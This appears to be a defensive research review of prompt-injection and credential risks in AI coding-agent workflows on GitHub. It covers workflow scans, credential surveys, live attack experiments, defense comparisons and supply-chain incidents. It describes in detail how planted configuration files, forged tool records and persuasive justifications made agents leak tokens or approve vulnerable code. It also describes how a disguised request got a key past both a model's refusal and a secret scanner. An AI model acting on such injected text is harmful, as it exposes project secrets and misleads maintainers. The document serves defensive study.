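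The 85 percent figure and the earlier scan's 41 percent measure different things. The 41 percent is the share of workflows with a dangerous path that had an effective guard. Ogenrwot and colleagues record whether a restriction exists, not whether it works, so their figure doesn't mean that 85 percent are safe. They also leave out general-purpose language-model steps, which probably include ai-inference. For named coding agents, the newer figure is the better guide to common practice.

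Their data also show that scans based on packaged actions are becoming less complete. In the second quarter of 2025, 74 percent of newly detected agent workflows used a vendor's packaged action. By the third quarter of 2026, the share had fallen to 42 percent, as more developers called the agent from a command line or used GitHub's own system, GitHub Agentic Workflows. Wang and colleagues found workflows by searching for packaged actions, so their method would now miss a large share of agent workflows.

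Logs record part of what an agent did, whereas workflow files show only what it may do. *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified 25,014 workflows built with GitHub's system in 5,051 repositories and saved logs for 6,040 of them. Only 59 of those, about 1 percent, had logs from runs started by `pull_request_target`, but these produced 13 percent of all the logs, or roughly 1,250 each over three months. A count of files therefore gives these workflows far too little weight for how often they run.

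Most of the logged workflows, 79 percent, ran on a schedule. Outsiders don't start these workflows, but a scheduled agent can still read text that outsiders wrote. In one Microsoft repository, a weekly workflow reads the feedback on merged pull requests and turns recurring requests into proposed changes to the project's standing instructions for Copilot. A comment could therefore end up in a configuration file that later agents follow. In the case that Khelifi and colleagues describe, a maintainer edited the proposal before merging it, and that review is the important check against this risk.

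The logs also contain an instance of the integrity filtering described in the previous section. An agent that was supposed to sort a new issue reported that it couldn't because the filter, working as intended, had blocked the issue's text.

### What developers say about agents' credentials

None of these studies covers agents that developers run on their own computers, where the agent often uses the developer's login. Only surveys cover those agents. LeadDev, which runs conferences for software managers, published early results from its own questionnaire in *Shai-Hulud shows engineering teams have a new AI security problem* (2026). Shai-Hulud is a self-spreading malicious program.

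| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Agents or AI tools can write to code repositories | 81% |
| Agents have read-only access | 7% |
| Agents use the same credentials and controls as human developers | Almost 25% |
| Agents have separate service accounts, without formal governance | 18% |
| Has not addressed agents' identity and access at all | 25% |
| Rotates or expires agents' credentials on a schedule | 15% |
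| Monitors agents for unusual behavior | 14% |
| Revokes access automatically when an agent no longer needs it | 10% |

The answer on shared credentials matters most here because it describes the set-up in the middle row of the reach table. Only 14 percent watch for unusual behavior, so many organizations would also be slow to notice misuse.

These numbers may not hold beyond LeadDev's audience. LeadDev's *The AI Impact Report 2026* (2026) draws on a sample of 591 engineering leaders but doesn't explain how LeadDev recruited them. LeadDev surveyed its own community for the previous edition, *The AI Impact Report 2025* (2025), and probably did so again. People who follow a publication about managing engineers may have adopted agents earlier than most. They are also describing their teams' practice from memory, and a manager may not know which token an agent uses on somebody's laptop. "Almost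 a quarter" suggests that sharing credentials is common, but it shouldn't be treated as an estimate for the industry.

A survey by Notion, Amplify and Vercel (2026) gives some support to the figure for write access. Among respondents who use agents, 10 percent said theirs were read-only, 65 percent said theirs could write with a human in the loop, and 25 percent reported full autonomy. These companies have a commercial interest in agents, and their question was not limited to code. But unlike LeadDev's 81 percent, their results separate agents that write with a human in the loop from fully autonomous ones. That matters because an agent that must wait for approval before each change is a much smaller risk than one that doesn't have to.

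Written limits on agents seem to be rare as well. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports only 31 genuine declarations of permissions in a search of 10,008 public repositories that contain agent configuration files. These files have no standard way to state permissions, and a project can set limits elsewhere, so the paper treats its result of under 1 percent as indicative.

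### Trusted accounts and private repositories

Wang and colleagues assume that maintainers' accounts are safe, so their 3.7 percent measures exposure to outsiders only. Their intermediate figures allow a rough estimate for stolen accounts. The program dropped 362 of 881 workflows because a guard would keep outsiders out, which left 519. For an attacker with an account that the guard admits, the number of open workflows is closer to 881, or up to 6.6 percent of those examined. This does not show how much agents add to the damage, since many such accounts could take the secrets without them. Measuring that would require comparing what each account can reach with and without the agents, as the reach table does for the invented project. Outsiders cannot make that comparison for real projects because lists of collaborators and the permissions of stored tokens are not public.

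A workflow can refer to an action by a version label, which the action's publisher can later move to different code, or by the unique fingerprint of one exact version. The November figures from Ogenrwot and colleagues show that workflows triggered by issues and comments used the fingerprint for only 24 percent of their packaged agent actions. For the rest, anyone who took over the publisher's account could replace the code that starts the agent, and every project that follows the label would use the new code at its next run.

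Recorded attempts are weak evidence that the attackers are mostly outsiders. Of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found, 29 came from accounts with no association with the project, and one came from an account that no longer exists. The other 13 came from the repository owner's own account, but 11 of those were bait that one person had placed in their own repositories for other people's agents. The evidence is weak because someone who had stolen a maintainer's account would have little need to hide text in an issue, so a search for hidden text is unlikely to find them.

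All of the scans also cover only public repositories. A company's private repositories usually receive no issues or pull requests from strangers, which removes most of the exposure that these studies measure. The remaining risk comes from employees, contractors and anyone who has stolen their credentials. Many of LeadDev's respondents probably work on private code, but their survey answers can't be matched to specific workflow files or tokens.

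## What live attack experiments show about pull-request content

In 2026, several research groups attacked working agents to test whether they would follow instructions in a stranger's text. Scans of workflow files can't test this, though they can find a path from such text to an agent's permissions. The experiments' results depend heavily on which part of a pull request contains the attack, and nearly all the experiments concern attackers with no standing in the project.

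### Real workflows in throwaway repositories

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject, a program that tests attacks in real GitHub repositories. For each run, it creates a new repository, installs a workflow that calls an agent, and opens an issue or pull request containing the attack. GitHub runs the workflow as it would for any other project. The program then checks whether the attack worked and deletes the repository.

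The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline (the maker of an open-source coding agent). Some attacks apply to only some workflows, which left 23 combinations of attack and workflow. The attack succeeded against at least one model in 15 of them. They ran each attack five times against each model they chose for it, and on GitHub all five runs always had the same result.

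The program can detect a stolen token by inspecting the repository for evidence, such as a public comment that contains the token. A misled review is harder to detect because the attack succeeds when the review omits a warning. Another language model judged those reviews, and the researchers checked each verdict by hand.

### The same instructions in two places

An attacker can put instructions in a pull request's description or in an agent configuration file that the pull request adds. Agent configuration files, including CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md, hold a project's standing instructions for agents, such as how to run its tests. GitInject tested both places for attacks that mislead the review and attacks that steal a credential.

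The pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw and a configuration file meant to mislead the review. The module checked a secret value with an ordinary comparison, which stops at the first wrong character, so an attacker who measures the response time can guess the value piece by piece. The configuration file stated that a separate security team handled such comparisons and that the reviewer should not flag them. Claude flagged the flaw when the file was absent, but with the file present, its review described the comparison as handled appropriately and raised only unrelated points.

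The theft relied on a default setting in GitHub's standard step for fetching code that leaves the job's token in a file on the runner. The injected instructions were for the agent to include that file's contents in its review comment, which anyone can read if the repository is public.

The table counts the attacks that succeeded against each model. It leaves out an attack on the owner's budget, described below.

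| Model | In a description or issue | In a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

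Six of the nine models resisted every attack in a description or issue, but seven followed the instructions in both configuration files. Placement also mattered in a test on Google's agent, which hides its API key (the key it uses to call the model) from the commands it runs. An injected command can still recover the key from the agent's own process. This theft failed in every run against all three Gemini models when the instruction was in the description, but succeeded in every run when the same instruction was in GEMINI.md.

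Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both attacks, so the weakness isn't inevitable. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the test, followed the instructions in both files. Isbarov and colleagues could not tell whether training, general capability or the vendor's own instructions made the difference, and two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend. Upgrading to a newer model therefore may not solve the problem.

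The attack on the owner's budget worked even against Opus 4.7 when placed in the pull-request description. The description was the maximum length and asked for a very long answer, which is hard to distinguish from a demanding but honest request. A successful attack cost the owner $1.11 in model fees, and a refusal still cost $0.32. These sums are small, but an attacker can open many pull requests for free.

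A planted issue also made Cline's agent publish a list of the owner's private repositories. A weakness of the same general kind led to an unauthorized release of Cline's own software in February 2026.

The researchers repeated the two configuration-file attacks with Claude Code on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Both succeeded in all five runs on each platform. Instructions in the description failed on GitLab, as they had on GitHub. On Hugging Face, the token theft worked from the description in all five runs, and the misled review worked in one of five. The researchers suspect but did not confirm that their Hugging Face agent gave the description the same authority as the configuration file. They wrote the workflows for both platforms themselves, so the results do not cover GitLab's own agent product.

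### Why the model never chooses to load the file

The model's training largely determines whether an agent follows a suspicious sentence in a pull-request description. But whether a file from an unmerged pull request counts as the project's own instructions depends on the agent's software, the ordinary program that gathers text and passes it to the model.

The agent's software accepts the attacker's file as project instructions before the review begins. The workflow fetches the code as it would look after a merge, which puts the file on the runner. The software then looks for a file with the expected name and passes its contents to the model as instructions from the project. Anthropic's action also instructs the model to "always read and follow" the file. By then, the model cannot reliably detect that a stranger wrote it.

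In the language of integrity models, the software endorses the file although nobody has read it. A safer program could load the file only from the default branch, where someone with write access has accepted it. That would block an outsider's unmerged file, but a file merged by an insider or someone with stolen credentials would still influence every later run. Vendors can't simply remove the file's authority, because a project needs a way to give its agents instructions they will follow.

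It is less clear that an outsider could use this route against the Claude and Codex workflows. Daelman explains in *PromptPwnd* that, by default, both vendors' actions do not run for users without write access. Both workflows also used the `pull_request` trigger, which gives a fork's pull request no secrets, including the API key the agent needs. Isbarov and colleagues switched the Gemini workflow to `pull_request_target` for that reason, but do not explain how the other two agents got their keys. The Claude and Codex results therefore apply most directly to pull requests from accounts with write access, or to projects that have removed these barriers.

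A thief with such an account can already take the project's secrets, so stealing the job's token adds little. Silencing the reviewer could help the thief more, since a harmful change must usually pass review before it reaches the default branch.

### What each defense leaves open

The researchers also tested defenses against nine of the eleven attacks, leaving out the two that arrive only through issues. They used five ordinary review tasks, such as spotting missing tests or outdated documentation, to measure how much each defense interfered with normal reviews.

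| Defense | Attacks that still succeed (of 9) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Do not store the job's token on disk | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files, including configuration files, before the agent starts | 3 | 4 |
| Token, tool and Markdown defenses together | 2 | 4 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |
| Run only for trusted authors (author filter) | 0 | 4 |
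| Full stack: token, tool and Markdown defenses plus the author filter | 0 | 3 |

Keeping the job's token off the disk is the obvious first step, since it takes a one-line change and doesn't disrupt ordinary tasks. It stops the three thefts of that token but not the theft of the Gemini API key, which is stored elsewhere. Restricting the agent's tools stops all four thefts but also blocks a task that legitimately needed a shell. Neither defense prevents an attacker from misleading the agent's review, because the agent only has to leave something out of its comment.

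Removing Markdown files stops the configuration-file attacks but also hides legitimate documentation from the reviewer. It may also leave other routes open, because Google's agent can load commands from another file type and Anthropic's action supports custom tools written as programs. The researchers did not test either route. A project that removes files by name also has to update its list whenever a vendor adds a new kind of configuration file.

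An agent that can only advise can't merge the attacker's change by itself. All nine attacks still reached their original goals, because misleading a review or leaking a key doesn't require permission to merge.

With the author filter, 0 of 9 attacks succeeded because they all came from authors outside the trusted list, and the filter refuses to run the agent for outsiders. The test therefore doesn't show how the agent behaves when the filter lets a malicious pull request through.

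The other rows allow a rough estimate for an attacker with a trusted account. Such an attacker passes the filter, so for a project that relies on the filter alone, the first row applies and 9 of 9 attacks would succeed. With the full stack, the other three defenses would still stop all but 2 of 9, the misleading description and the attack on the budget. This assumes that the agent treats a trusted author's pull request like anyone else's, which the experiment did not test. Still, 2 of 9 is a better guide than 0 of 9 for a project worried about stolen accounts.

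GitHub can also require a maintainer to approve each outsider's run before the agent starts. Once the maintainer approves a run, the agent is as exposed as it would be without this step, so the protection depends on the maintainer first checking the pull request's description and any configuration files as well as the code.

### How much five runs can establish

When an attack fails five times out of five, its true success rate may still be well above zero. Isbarov and colleagues calculate margins with the Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples. After no successes in n runs, the upper limit of the 95 percent interval is

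z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96.

If an attack fails in all five attempts, the upper limit on its true success rate is 43.4 percent. If it succeeds in all five, the true rate could be as low as 56.6 percent. The earlier example of 40 attempts used an invented success rate of 10 percent per injection. At that rate, an attack would fail five times in a row 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). Lowering the upper limit to 5 percent would take 73 consecutive failures.

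The zeros in the table of models therefore don't show that a stranger's text is safe in a description. The contrast between configuration files and descriptions is better supported, because it held across several models and when the attacks were reworded. The researchers had a model write ten paraphrases of each of the two attacks for each location and ran them against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 configuration-file versions succeeded and all 20 description versions failed. But an attacker who studies one target and revises the text after each failure might do better than these paraphrases.

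### What simulators miss

Researchers usually test agents in simulators, where a program returns made-up responses instead of calling real tools. This is cheaper and safer than running real workflows. To see what simulators miss, Isbarov and colleagues compared three of them with live results in 69 matched cases. The attack had succeeded on GitHub in 14 of those cases.

| Simulator | Real attacks missed (of 14) | False alarms (of 55) | Overall agreement |
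|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu matched the actual outcomes more often than AgentDojo because they predicted that every attack would fail, and most did. They therefore missed all the attacks that succeeded.

The simulators missed attacks mainly because they contain no real runner. When an agent follows an injected instruction and looks for the token file, the simulated shell returns nothing, and the simulator records a failed attack. The false alarms occur when the simulator lets the agent send out data that GitHub's real environment would block. None of the three simulators was designed to imitate a GitHub runner, and one with those details could do better.

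One discarded attack is especially relevant to stolen accounts because it worked from the repository owner's account but not from an outsider's fork. A pull request added a test whose error message contained instructions, and an agent that repairs failing tests read the message in the log. In all five runs, the agent moved a release's version label to new, unreviewed code, so projects that rely on the label would receive that code. From a fork, the workflow never started because GitHub omits information the workflow requires.

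The researchers dropped the attack because it needs write access, which they assumed the attacker lacked. It does work for a thief who has write access, but such a thief could often move the label by hand, so the agent may provide concealment rather than new permissions.

### Flaws in products that people already used

Researchers have also found ways to steal credentials from agents that vendors had released. In December 2025, Daelman of Aikido described an attack on a private copy of Google's Gemini CLI repository. A planted issue caused the issue-sorting agent to write its own access keys into the issue's public text. Google fixed the workflow within four days.

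Daelman also tested Anthropic's action with its caller gate open to everyone and reports that an attacker who could start it could almost always obtain a privileged token. This was true even when the agent fetched the attacker's text with its own tools, a path the workflow scan would probably miss.

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published the Comment and Control attack. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that it worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. Guan, assisted by two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, used pull-request titles, issues and comments to make the agents reveal credentials. According to a copy of Guan's account on ThreatCluster, Google's agent publicly posted its own API key, and Google paid a $1,337 bounty for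 the report.

GitHub's agent had three extra protections outside the model: removing credentials from the agent's environment, scanning its output for secrets and restricting its network access. Guan reports bypassing all three. Several layers of defense can therefore all fail if an attacker has time to study each one.

Microsoft showed that Anthropic's action could expose a credential through its file-reading tool. The action ran shell commands in a sandbox (a restricted environment) stripped of credentials, but it ran the file-reading tool outside the sandbox, in the agent's own process. Injected text could direct this tool to a system file that lists the process's settings, including the key for Anthropic's service.

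Microsoft worded the request as a compliance check and asked for the key in a slightly altered form, because the model might have refused to print a recognizable key and GitHub's scanner might have hidden it. The request got past both defenses. Microsoft ran the test in its own laboratory, with the action open to users without write access.

Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, 2026. Anthropic fixed it on May 5, in Claude Code 2.1.128, by blocking the reading tool from several sensitive system files, and Microsoft published its account in June. The fix closes this route however persuasive the injected text is, but the agent can still read credentials in ordinary files it has permission to open. Microsoft therefore recommends that no workflow combine untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally.

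### Forged records of a review

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe an attack they call agent data injection. The attacker forges information that the agent uses to do what its user asked, and doesn't need to inject an instruction.

In one pull-request case, a developer asks an agent to review a change and merge it if it looks good. The agent first fetches the description and would normally fetch the changed code next. But the attacker has written part of the description to imitate the agent's own record of its tool use, so the agent appears to have already fetched the code and found a harmless correction. The agent approves this nonexistent correction and merges the real change, which is malicious.

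The attack is possible because only special markers separate the description from the genuine tool records, and the attacker can imitate those markers. A conventional program would reject a slightly wrong imitation, but a language model may accept it. The researchers had to trick the models into revealing the format of these records, which doesn't always work.

Choi and colleagues confirmed the attack on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, but did not give a success rate for this case. All three agents ask the user to confirm before merging, but this offers limited protection because the agent has just described the pull request as safe. A developer who opened the actual change could catch the attack, but would be repeating the work they had given to the agent.

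The researchers also forged a comment author's identity. A developer told an agent to apply only the fix a maintainer had suggested in an issue. An outsider's comment contained what looked like a second comment, labeled with a maintainer's name and role. All three agents accepted the false label and proposed running the outsider's command.

This is a serious problem for any project that relies on the model to check who wrote a comment. A filter outside the model, such as the one GitHub Next describes, should identify the author correctly because it uses GitHub's record of who wrote the comment. But if the filter admits a comment from a returning contributor, the text could still imitate a maintainer's.

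The paper's reported success rates come from other tests. In one set, models answered questions about structured data, such as who had written a GitHub comment. Forged entries misled the six models tested in 31.3 to 43.3 percent of cases. In another set, an agent running GPT-5.2 worked in an altered version of AgentDojo, with tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace messages. Attacks using forged data succeeded 49.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for ordinary injected instructions.

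Most defenses had been built to find instructions and did poorly against forged data, though others helped more. A filter for injected text caught none of the 108 forged-data attacks. A second model that checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request reduced the attack success rate only to 45.4 percent, because the actions did match the request.

| Defense | Forged-data attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
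|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes attached to the names of data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules limiting the agent's actions | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of where data came from | 0% | 36.5% |

The random codes work because an outsider can't predict them and so can't put the right one in a forged field, but they don't help with text that has no named fields. Strict tracking, which applies the flow rules from access-control theory, stopped every attack but also kept the agent from finishing most of its ordinary work. None of these figures measures the pull-request attack directly, because the simulated tasks involved no code review. They do show that an agent's resistance to injected instructions is a poor predictor of its resistance to forged data.

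### Persuading the reviewer with an argument

An attacker can also argue that a bad change is good, without tampering with the instructions or the records. The reach model leaves out this kind of persuasion. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, tested it with 33 known vulnerabilities from 20 real projects. They reversed the fix for each vulnerability and submitted the result to a private copy of the project's AI reviewer, either Claude Code or a commercial product called CodeRabbit.

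With a neutral description, the reviewers rejected 29 of the 33 changes. The researchers then added ready-made claims, such as that an expert had written the code or that it was certainly correct. These claims gave the attacker no reliable advantage. Only one previously rejected change passed review, and the reviewer rejected it in all five repeat tests. Sometimes the claims backfired. In one review, Claude Code wrote that security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments.

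Detailed technical arguments worked much better. The researchers had another model write a justification for each change and revise it in response to the reviewer's objections, up to ten times. Of the 33 changes, 32 passed. Four of these had already passed with a neutral description, so the arguments reversed 28 of the 29 rejections. One justification included a false mathematical proof that the vulnerability could not exist, and the reviewer gave that change a perfect score for security.

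Each revision cost less than $2. When the researchers resubmitted the successful versions, Claude Code accepted them in 76 percent of repeat reviews and CodeRabbit in 66 percent. An attacker can therefore test revisions cheaply until one passes, while the project's maintainers see only the finished pull request.

To rehearse an attack, an attacker needs a good copy of the reviewer. For public projects, an outsider can often build one from the published workflow. For a company's private code, an employee or a thief with an employee's account can do this much more easily than an outsider. This may be one of the more important ways AI review helps an insider, although the researchers didn't test it.

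The best defense in the study was to hide the author's explanation of the change from reviewers. When the researchers removed the description and, where necessary, the commit message and code comments, the reviewers again caught every change they had missed because of the author's arguments. But reviewers also need to know what a change is for. A project could run one review without the explanation to look for vulnerabilities and another with it to judge whether the change does what the author intended.

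A false result from a security tool can also mislead a reviewer. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models pairs of vulnerable and corrected functions, along with notes from a code-analysis program. False notes that a safety check was present reduced detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False warnings that a check was missing did not significantly reduce accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

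Telling the models to be skeptical did not reliably help. Checking each note in a separate step recovered 12 points for one model and produced a smaller, statistically uncertain gain for another. An outsider can only paste a false result into a pull request, but someone who can edit the workflow may be able to alter the real tool's output. The experiment therefore suggests another way for a trusted account to influence an agent, though Liu and Gao tested isolated functions, not a working pipeline.

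### Whether the author's standing changes the verdict

If AI reviewers are more lenient toward maintainers, a stolen maintainer account would help an attacker get a bad change approved, even without any new permissions. There is little evidence on whether they are. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that claiming expertise didn't help, but this doesn't show how reviewers treat actual maintainers. They also cite earlier work by Moon and colleagues, in which AI judges rejected code more often when it was attributed to a novice.

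The closest evidence comes from tests that attach information about the author to a piece of code. Liu and Gao summarize an experiment by Shahriar and colleagues in which author attributions, descriptions of the task and earlier verdicts affected all eight models tested. This information mainly changed how readily the models reported a problem, and had little effect on how well they told vulnerable code from safe code.

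*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), apparently the same study, reports that models found on average about 25 percentage points fewer of the vulnerabilities in one collection of code when the prompt stressed the benefit of keeping the pipeline moving than when the wording was neutral. That figure measures the effect of how the task was described, not who the author was, so it doesn't show how much a maintainer's name would help.

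However, Liu and Gao also cite a 100-sample test by Thornton in which misleading code comments had no significant effect on leading models.

Human reviewers may also be influenced by an author's standing. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) reports that a label showing the author's seniority biased reviews. It also describes earlier work by Yabesi and colleagues, which found that seniority affected how long reviewers spent on a pull request but not how they judged the code's quality. AI reviewers could have learned similar habits from human writing, but that is speculation.

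None of these experiments compared how an agent handles the same harmful pull request from a real maintainer's account and from a newcomer's when the agent can see GitHub's own record of each author's standing. GitInject could probably run that comparison with few changes. It would need many more than five runs per account, because five could easily miss a moderate difference, such as 20 percent approval for the newcomer and 40 percent for the maintainer.

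## Incidents that combined stolen credentials with agents or automated workflows

Most of the laboratory attacks assume an outsider, so they reveal little about an attacker who already has somebody's login. Real incidents fill part of that gap, because in most of the well-documented ones the attacker obtained a working token early on and investigators later reconstructed what happened next. The important question in each case is whether an agent gave the attacker anything that the token alone would not have.

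### Malware that used its victims' agents

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects, with about six million installs a week. On August 26, 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* gives the company's own account of the attack.

The Nx repository had a workflow that checked the titles of new pull requests. It used the `pull_request_target` trigger and copied each title into a shell command without sanitizing it, so the runner would execute any commands a stranger put there. The job's token could write to the whole repository. GitHub made read-only tokens the default for new repositories in February 2023, but older repositories, including Nx, kept their previous setting.

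The attacker used that token to create a side branch, replaced one of Nx's scripts there with a malicious one, and started the publishing workflow on that branch. The workflow ran the script with access to Nx's npm token, and the script sent the token out. The attacker then deleted the branch and the records of the runs. In the reach model, this takes two rounds, both without an agent, first from a title to write access and then from write access to the publishing secret.

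An AI tool may have helped write the vulnerable workflow. Xebia, a consultancy, noticed a "Generated with Claude Code" label on it. The label does not show who chose the dangerous trigger, and Xebia thinks that none of the people involved knew of the danger. GitHub Security Lab found that Nx had corrected the workflow on the default branch, but two other branches still had the vulnerable version. At the time, GitHub ran workflows with this trigger from whichever branch the pull request targeted, so an attacker could target an uncorrected one.

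As soon as a developer installed one of the malicious packages, it ran a script that collected GitHub and npm tokens and other settings. The script then checked whether the machine had a command-line agent from Anthropic, Google or Amazon. If so, it started the agent with its usual confirmation requests switched off and prompted it to list files that might be valuable, such as keys, configuration files or cryptocurrency wallets. The malware uploaded what it gathered to a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account.

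*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, measures how well the AI step worked. Wiz collected leaked data from more than 1,000 of the at least 1,700 users whose secrets became public.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Victims with at least one AI tool installed | About 50% |
| Claude runs that ended in a refusal | Almost 25% |
| Gemini runs that failed because of default limits on folders | Almost 25% |
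| Cases in which the AI step sent out any data | Under 25% |
| Valid secrets in the 20,000 files sent out | Under 100 |

The success rate appears to be a share of all victims, because Wiz found such files in 250 of more than a thousand cases. Only half of the victims had an AI tool, so the step worked for somewhat less than half of those it could have affected. Some tools had no credit or no valid login. Many searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. The attacker also rewrote the prompt at least twice during the attack, and one version that presented the task as an authorized penetration test led to refusals.

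The plain script did far more damage than the agents. It exposed a GitHub token for each of the 1,700 users, and the whole incident leaked more than 2,000 verified secrets. The agents accounted for under 5 percent of those secrets, though the two counts may come from somewhat different samples.

The agents gave the malware no extra permissions, because it already ran as the developer and could open the same files. They could only help it choose which files were worth taking. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* argues that ordinary search code, written and tested in advance, would have been more reliable. That assessment is based on early attacks of this kind. A newer agent would probably search better, though it might also refuse more often. Refusals are not a dependable protection, since malware can use its own model. Wiz mentions a sample called PromptLock that ran a model locally,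 where no AI provider could monitor it.

In the second stage of the attack, which did not need an agent, someone used the leaked GitHub tokens with a simple Python script to make more than 6,700 private repositories public. Wiz found thousands of valid credentials in these repositories, which came from at least 480 accounts. One organization had more than 700 repositories exposed. Days later, someone used two stolen accounts to publish over 500 repositories belonging to another organization, again without needing an agent.

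Slow revocation probably helped the attacker more than the AI tools did. Almost 90 percent of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub removed the repositories that held the secrets. The share fell to roughly 5 percent only after GitHub revoked the tokens in bulk.

Nx replaced its stored npm token with trusted publishing. It also began requiring a person to approve each npm release with a second login factor, and to approve workflow runs for every outside contributor. These changes covered the npm packages, but Nx published a code editor extension through a separate pipeline, which an attacker exploited nine months later.

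### How an issue could lead to Cline's publishing token

The Cline incident began with an agent. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) describes a workflow that Cline added on December 21, 2025, to sort incoming issues. The workflow ran Anthropic's GitHub action, configured so that anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue. The agent had shell access.

Its token could read the repository and edit issues but could not push code. The danger came from the cache, where GitHub keeps files between workflow runs so that later runs need not download them again. Cline's triage workflow shared a cache with the nightly release workflow because both ran on the default branch.

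An injected issue title could make the agent run commands on the runner. An attacker could then fill the cache past 10 gigabytes, the point at which GitHub discards older entries, and store altered files under the names the release workflow would look for. At the next nightly build, the release workflow would load those files and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing secrets.

A list of the token's permissions would show none of this, so someone who calculated the reach of Cline's agent from its token alone would have concluded that the agent could not affect a release. The reach model is accurate only if its user counts shared storage as a way for one workflow to pass data to another.

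The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026. Cline did not act on the report until Khan made it public on February 9, and then removed the vulnerable workflows within half an hour. It also began replacing the exposed credentials, but somebody deleted the wrong npm token. Cline checked its organization's management page on npm, which showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed token, which still worked.

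On February 17, an unknown party used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on the user's machine. Cline published a corrected version and revoked the token about eight hours after the release. It then compared its releases since December with the source code and found no other unauthorized version.

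The attacker therefore did the damage with a long-lived npm token rather than the agent's own credential. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have obtained the token through the agent, and credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly workflows. But the post-mortem does not trace the theft, so the agent is the likely but unproven source of the token.

If the agent was the source of the compromise, it played a much larger part than the agents in the Nx attack did, because it let a person with no access run commands in Cline's pipeline. A conventional script that sorts issues by keyword would not have needed to provide shell access. Rizwan calls the arrangement "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

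After that first step, nothing in the chain depended on AI. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* already lists a case that combined `pull_request_target`, a poisoned cache and a stolen long-lived credential. The stolen token worked without the agent, and the unauthorized release came eight days after Cline removed the triage workflow.

A thief with a Cline developer's account would have gained much less from the same agent, because they could probably have taken the publishing secret by editing a workflow. The thief might still have preferred to use the agent to avoid exposing the stolen account, since an odd issue from a stranger would not point to it.

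Cline removed its AI triage workflows and decided that any future ones would be read-only and have no shell access. It stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials and moved npm releases to trusted publishing. Staff who replace a credential must now test that the old one no longer works. This test is the change that would have prevented the February 17 release, however the token had been exposed.

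### From one library to GitHub's own code

In six minutes on May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). TanStack already used trusted publishing, so it had no long-lived npm token to steal.

NVD's *CVE-2026-45321*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how the attacker got around this. A pwn request let the attacker run code in TanStack's pipeline and poison the cache. When a legitimate workflow later ran, the attacker took the short-lived publishing credential from the runner's memory and did not have to change the publishing workflow.

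The malicious TanStack packages therefore carried valid provenance, a signed record of the workflow that published a package, so users could not identify them by missing provenance. In August 2025, missing provenance had helped Nx see that malicious packages had not come from its own pipeline.

The attacks on Cline and TanStack both used a poisoned cache to get from an exposed workflow to a release workflow. Attackers got in through an agent at Cline and an ordinary pwn request at TanStack. An agent with a shell can therefore create the same exposure as a pwn request, which is an older and well-known workflow flaw. A project that has removed its pwn requests can bring that exposure back by adding such an agent.

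A contributor to Nx was among the people who installed a malicious TanStack package. According to Hsu's *Postmortem*, the contributor was working in a project outside Nx's own organization. That project was set to reject any package version less than seven days old, and the malicious version was 77 minutes old. But the project's package installer, an older version of pnpm, did not support the setting and ignored it without a warning.

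The malware took the login token for GitHub's command-line program from the contributor's machine. According to Hsu's timeline, the attacker used the token to push a new workflow to an Nx repository 50 seconds after the installation. The workflow was meant to send out secrets belonging to the whole organization, and the attacker had forged the commit's author to resemble a trusted bot. The attacker also deleted records of workflow runs named after CodeQL, a standard security scan.

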